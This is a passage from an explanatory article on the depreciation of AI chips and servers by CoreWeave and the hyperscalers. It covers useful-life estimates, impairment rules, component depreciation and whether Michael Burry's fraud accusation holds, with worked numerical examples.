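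Amazon depreciated its servers over four years until 2022. If CoreWeave used a four-year life instead of a six-year one, its yearly depreciation on each $1 billion of new equipment would rise by half, from $167 million to $250 million. The increase would be steeper for equipment already in use, because a company that changes its estimate spreads the remaining book value over the remaining life. A two-year-old server on a six-year schedule still has two-thirds of its cost on the books. CoreWeave would have to charge that over two years instead of four, doubling the yearly expense.

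Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, defends the six-year life by pointing to demand for the company's older chips, including the renewals already described. He has an obvious interest in defending it, but some lenders have accepted part of the same risk. In 2026 CoreWeave took out a loan that lasts longer than the customer contracts behind it. The lenders must think that after those contracts end, CoreWeave will probably be able to make the remaining repayments from new rentals or the rest of its business. Their decision is stronger evidence than Intrator's assurances because they stand to lose money if they are wrong, although a lender can charge a higher interest rate to compensate for its doubts.

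Nvidia's support makes CoreWeave a less independent test of how long chips last. Nvidia owns shares in the company and has promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else. The promise gives CoreWeave a good reason to expect its chips to keep earning money, and probably reassures lenders. But it shows only that Nvidia is willing to pay for the capacity, and Nvidia has its own interest in the value of old chips. Nvidia would also have to pay the most when demand for computing was weak and its own chip sales were probably falling.

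## Do accountants think the estimates are wrong?

Accounting specialists have been less critical of the hyperscalers than Burry was, but they have their own criticisms. Steve Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable, and blames US accounting rules for making depreciation a poor guide to performance. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, expects companies to shorten their six-year lives but rejects the word "fraud". Rajgopal, a professor of accounting at Columbia Business School, says the fact that old chips still work does not prove the accounting is right.

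### What the rules require

US accounting rules do not set a useful life for GPUs. A company must spread an asset's cost, less its residual value (what it expects to recover on disposal), over the period it expects to use the asset itself. The accounting firm PwC, whose guide Usvyatsky quotes, calls depreciation "a process of allocation, not of valuation". A chip's book value therefore need not match its market price, and a fall in that price doesn't by itself show that the useful life is wrong.

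Two companies can also depreciate the same chip over different periods. Usvyatsky gives physical reasons, such as the greater heat stress of continuous training and the benefits of liquid cooling. Cooper points to replacement plans, since one company may want to sell its chips early while another keeps them until they are worthless.

Residual value makes that difference less important than it seems. Suppose one company plans to run a $40,000 chip for six years and then scrap it, while another plans to sell the same chip after three years for $16,000. The first records $6,667 a year in depreciation. The second has only $24,000 to spread over three years, so it records $8,000 a year. If it expected to get nothing for the chip, it would record $13,333 a year.

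Burry's $176 billion figure is close to what you get by depreciating the chips to zero over three years. If they were still worth 40 per cent of their cost after three years, the $100 billion gap in the earlier example of level spending would shrink to $20 billion. But Rajgopal notes that the market for used AI chips is thin, so the hyperscalers could hardly count on that price if they all sold at once.

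A company that changes its estimate applies the new one only to later periods and doesn't revise profits it has already reported. The table shows the yearly charge on a $60,000 server with no residual value.

| Year | Six years throughout | Six years, cut to four after year two | Four years throughout | Four years, raised to six after year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
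| 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| 5 | $10,000 | 0 | 0 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $10,000 | 0 | 0 | $7,500 |

Suppose a company buys a server for $60,000, depreciates it evenly to zero over six years, and after two years cuts its total life to four. The annual charge doubles from $10,000 to $20,000, as it would for CoreWeave's two-year-old servers. A four-year life from the start would have meant a charge of $15,000 a year, so profit was $5,000 too high in each of the first two years and will be $5,000 too low in each of the next two.

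The last column is closer to what the hyperscalers did. After the extension, depreciation on the server is $7,500 a year, compared with $10,000 if the company had assumed six years from the start. An extension therefore raises profits by more than the longer life alone would justify, though the extra boost fades as the company replaces its older servers. Cooper considers this treatment of changed estimates one of the two real problems with hyperscaler depreciation.

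### When a company must write chips down

Burry expects large write-downs, but US rules make an impairment fairly hard to trigger. The company adds up the cash it expects from using the equipment and eventually disposing of it, without discounting, so a dollar due in four years counts as much as a dollar today. Only if the total is less than the book value does the company write the equipment down to its fair value, which is roughly what a buyer would pay.

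After two years on a six-year schedule, the same $60,000 server has a book value of $40,000. If the company expects it to bring in $11,000 a year for four more years, the total is $44,000 and the server passes the impairment test, though a buyer who wanted a 10 per cent return would pay only about $34,900 for that income. If the forecast drops to $9,000 a year, the total is $36,000, the server fails, and the company must write it down to about $28,500. A modest change in the forecast therefore takes the loss from zero to $11,500. International rules use discounted cash flows, so they would have produced a smaller loss earlier.

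Companies also usually test assets for impairment in groups, so cash from strong assets can offset shortfalls from weak ones. Meta's chips generate revenue jointly with its software, data and engineers, which makes the cash from any one chip hard to measure. A company can therefore report no impairment even if some of its chips are worth much less than their book value. If Burry is right about obsolescence, the cost may first appear as shorter useful lives and early retirements, as it did at Amazon.

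### Cooper's defence of the estimates

Cooper thinks managers have good reason to choose realistic useful lives for equipment. If they choose lives that are too long, they will later have to report higher depreciation or a loss on equipment they retire early, and explain it to investors. He cites Amazon's charge of about $920 million as an example of such a correction, but says it doesn't prove the earlier estimates were wrong.

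This incentive is probably weak at the moment. Fast growth in spending can postpone the reversal for years, and the reversal does not change the profits that managers have already reported. Cooper concedes that companies may leave losses on disposal out of the adjusted profit figures they present to investors.

Cooper's main criticism is that US rules don't require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. International rules do, if a part's cost is significant compared with the whole. For example, an aircraft's airframe can have a different life from its other major parts. Cooper says early depreciation on AI infrastructure may well be lower than it would be if companies had to separate the parts.

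Suppose a company buys $100 million of AI equipment, half of it chips that will last four years and half racks, power and cooling equipment that will last eight. If the company depreciates the two halves separately, it charges $18.75 million a year for the first four years, $12.5 million for the chips and $6.25 million for the rest. If it depreciates everything over the average life of six years, it charges only $16.7 million a year, which is too little at the start even though the average is accurate.

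The size of this effect depends on how much sooner the chips wear out or go out of date than the equipment around them. If GPUs last six years, separating them makes less difference. Outsiders can't tell from the published accounts. Cooper and Burry both think early depreciation may be too low, but Cooper attributes this to what the rules allow and doesn't accuse managers of manipulating their profits.

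### A correct life can still flatter early profits

Even if companies depreciated GPUs over a separate and accurate life, equal yearly charges would still be too low at the start if a GPU earns most of its money early, as the MBI Deep Dives investor conceded. The table shows a $36,000 GPU that earns $48,000 over six years after running costs. One set of columns uses straight-line depreciation, and the other makes each year's charge proportional to that year's earnings.

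| Year | Earnings | Straight-line charge | Profit | Charge following earnings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $11,250 | $3,750 |
| 2 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $9,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $6,750 | $2,250 |
| 4 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 0 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| 5 | $4,000 | $6,000 | −$2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 | $2,000 | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,500 | $500 |

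Both methods give a total profit of $12,000. The straight-line method shows three-quarters of that profit in the first year and losses in the last two years, even though the owner is right to keep the GPU running throughout.

The same GPU would fail the US impairment test after two years if the company tested it alone, because its book value would be $24,000 and it would earn only $21,000 more. If the company tested it together with one new GPU of the same kind, the pair would pass, with a book value of $60,000 and $69,000 still to earn. A company that keeps buying new chips can therefore pass the test even if its older chips would fail on their own.

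Zeoli applies this argument to real rents, using the H100 bought in late 2023, whose early earnings were high. Straight-line depreciation of $6,667 a year equals 21 per cent of the cash the chip generates in its first year and 56 per cent in its sixth. He then models a fleet of such chips. If the fleet stays the same size, depreciation equals 40 per cent of the cash it generates. If the fleet grows by 50 per cent a year, 61 per cent of the chips are two years old or younger, and depreciation equals only 31 per cent. Growth therefore raises the owner's profit margin by about nine percentage points, and the margin falls back when growth stops, even if every chip works as planned.

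The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size depends heavily on the exceptional rents of 2023. An H100 bought in October 2025, just before rents rose, has not had its earnings fall in the same way. Heavier depreciation at the start would have understated its owner's early profits.

US accounting rules don't require straight-line depreciation. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), an abridged version of Usvyatsky's analysis, calls it an industry convention and says companies may use any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more in the early years. It also says used H100s have sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. That is weaker evidence for faster depreciation than it sounds, because a six-year straight-line schedule also leaves only half the cost on the books after three years.

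Zeoli recommends a textbook method called sum-of-years-digits. The numbers one to six add up to 21, so a chip with a six-year life is charged 6/21 of its cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. On a $40,000 chip, the annual charge falls from about $11,400 to $1,900. He says the method closely tracks the cash a chip generates and nobody in the industry uses it. On his own figures, the fit for a single chip is loose, since the charge is 35 per cent of the cash in the first year, more than 50 per cent in the second and 16 per cent in the last. Across a fleet these errors mostly cancel out, and depreciation stays at 40 or 41 per cent of cash however fast the fleet grows.

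He also compares GPU owners unfavourably with car-rental companies, which revise their depreciation every quarter using used-car prices. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 after the resale value of electric cars fell. GPU owners could learn something from this, but resale prices matter much more to a rental company, which plans to sell its cars while they are still worth a lot, than to a company that runs its chips until they are obsolete.

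### Rajgopal's three questions

Rajgopal thinks people in the dispute have mixed up three questions that each need separate evidence: whether companies are depreciating chips too slowly, whether they are spending enough just to keep up with competitors, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund.

Burry's remark about Nvidia's two- to three-year product cycle is less relevant to depreciation than to what a company must spend to hold its competitive position and sales volume, which investors sometimes call maintenance spending. Warren Buffett used the idea in his 1986 letter to shareholders and admitted that the figure can only be an estimate. A hyperscaler might have to buy new chips every two years because its rivals do, even though its old ones will earn money for six. A six-year useful life would then be right, but investors who used depreciation to measure what the business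 must spend would underestimate it. Depreciation can also overstate that spending, because the cost of a given amount of computing is falling fast and a company may be able to replace an old chip's output cheaply.

The $36,000 GPU shows why the cost of funding needs separate treatment. If its earnings arrive at the end of each year, the GPU returns about 12.6 per cent a year. That makes it worth buying if a company's investors require 10 per cent but not if they require 15 per cent, whichever depreciation method the company uses.

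To find out how much an outsider can learn, Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because its figures are easier to read, since it does not rent computing power to outsiders, and because it has said more than its rivals about how many chips it has. Rental prices are least useful for fleets like Meta's, where the chips' value depends on what they add to the company's own business. He wants companies to give investors enough information to test each of the three questions separately.

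### What investors can check now

Usvyatsky doubted six-year lives before Burry publicly attacked them. In July 2024 she argued that they might be unsustainable as data centres moved from general-purpose central processing units (CPUs) to GPUs. In December 2025 she said she expected companies that depreciate GPUs over six years to follow Amazon and shorten the period.

She thinks critics are wrong to say that companies deliberately lengthened the estimated lives of GPUs. Between 2022 and 2024, Amazon and Alphabet extended the estimated lives of servers as a class, in data centres where CPUs often did most of the computing. GPUs later became a larger share of the equipment covered by the same estimates. She thinks a better criticism is that companies didn't review their estimates when the mix changed. That is a fair criticism of companies that have kept their older estimates, but it doesn't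 apply to Meta, which reviewed its estimate in 2025.

Usvyatsky advises investors to look for companies whose estimates of hardware's useful life are far outside the industry's range. This could expose one careless company, but it can't test Burry's claim that the whole industry has made the same mistake.

It is more useful to check the assets that companies have not yet started to depreciate, like Oracle's $40 billion under construction. The National Law Review article put the hyperscalers' total at more than $100 billion in December 2025. If that were all servers with six-year lives, it would eventually add about $16.7 billion a year to depreciation, but the real increase will be smaller because the total includes buildings, which last longer. Today's depreciation is therefore lower than what the companies will soon have to record, whichever useful life is right. A GPU that waits a year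 for a building or a power connection also gets a year closer to obsolescence before its owner records any depreciation on it.

### Is "fraud" the right word?

An estimate can turn out to be wrong without being an accounting error, let alone fraud. Usvyatsky explains that to call a useful life an error, critics would have to show that it was unreasonable given the information available at the time, or that the company hadn't followed the rules. The auditors would also have to have been mistaken, because a company needs evidence that satisfies them before it lengthens or shortens a useful life.

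An error in the estimates is fraud only if managers knew that their figures were misleading, or were reckless about whether they were. An internal plan to scrap GPUs after three years would be serious evidence against a company that depreciated them over six, as would a study by its own engineers that the finance department had ignored. Burry's post contained no such evidence. He inferred the problem from Nvidia's product cycle and the direction in which the companies had changed their estimates.

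The companies also published the longer lives, often with the effect on profit, which let outsiders criticise them. This makes deliberate deception less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the companies have not published their evidence for how long GPUs last. An estimate that was reasonable in 2022 could become unreasonable if a company kept it after its own records showed that GPUs were leaving service much sooner.

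No regulator, auditor or restatement of past accounts appears to have supported the accusation so far. In November 2026, US newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges, according to *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* in Hürriyet Daily News. Tangermann (2026) noted in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* that it was unclear which accounting issues the SEC was examining. Nvidia sells the chips, but its customers decide how quickly to depreciate them, so an inquiry into Nvidia's books is not evidence that the hyperscalers' useful-life estimates are fraudulent.
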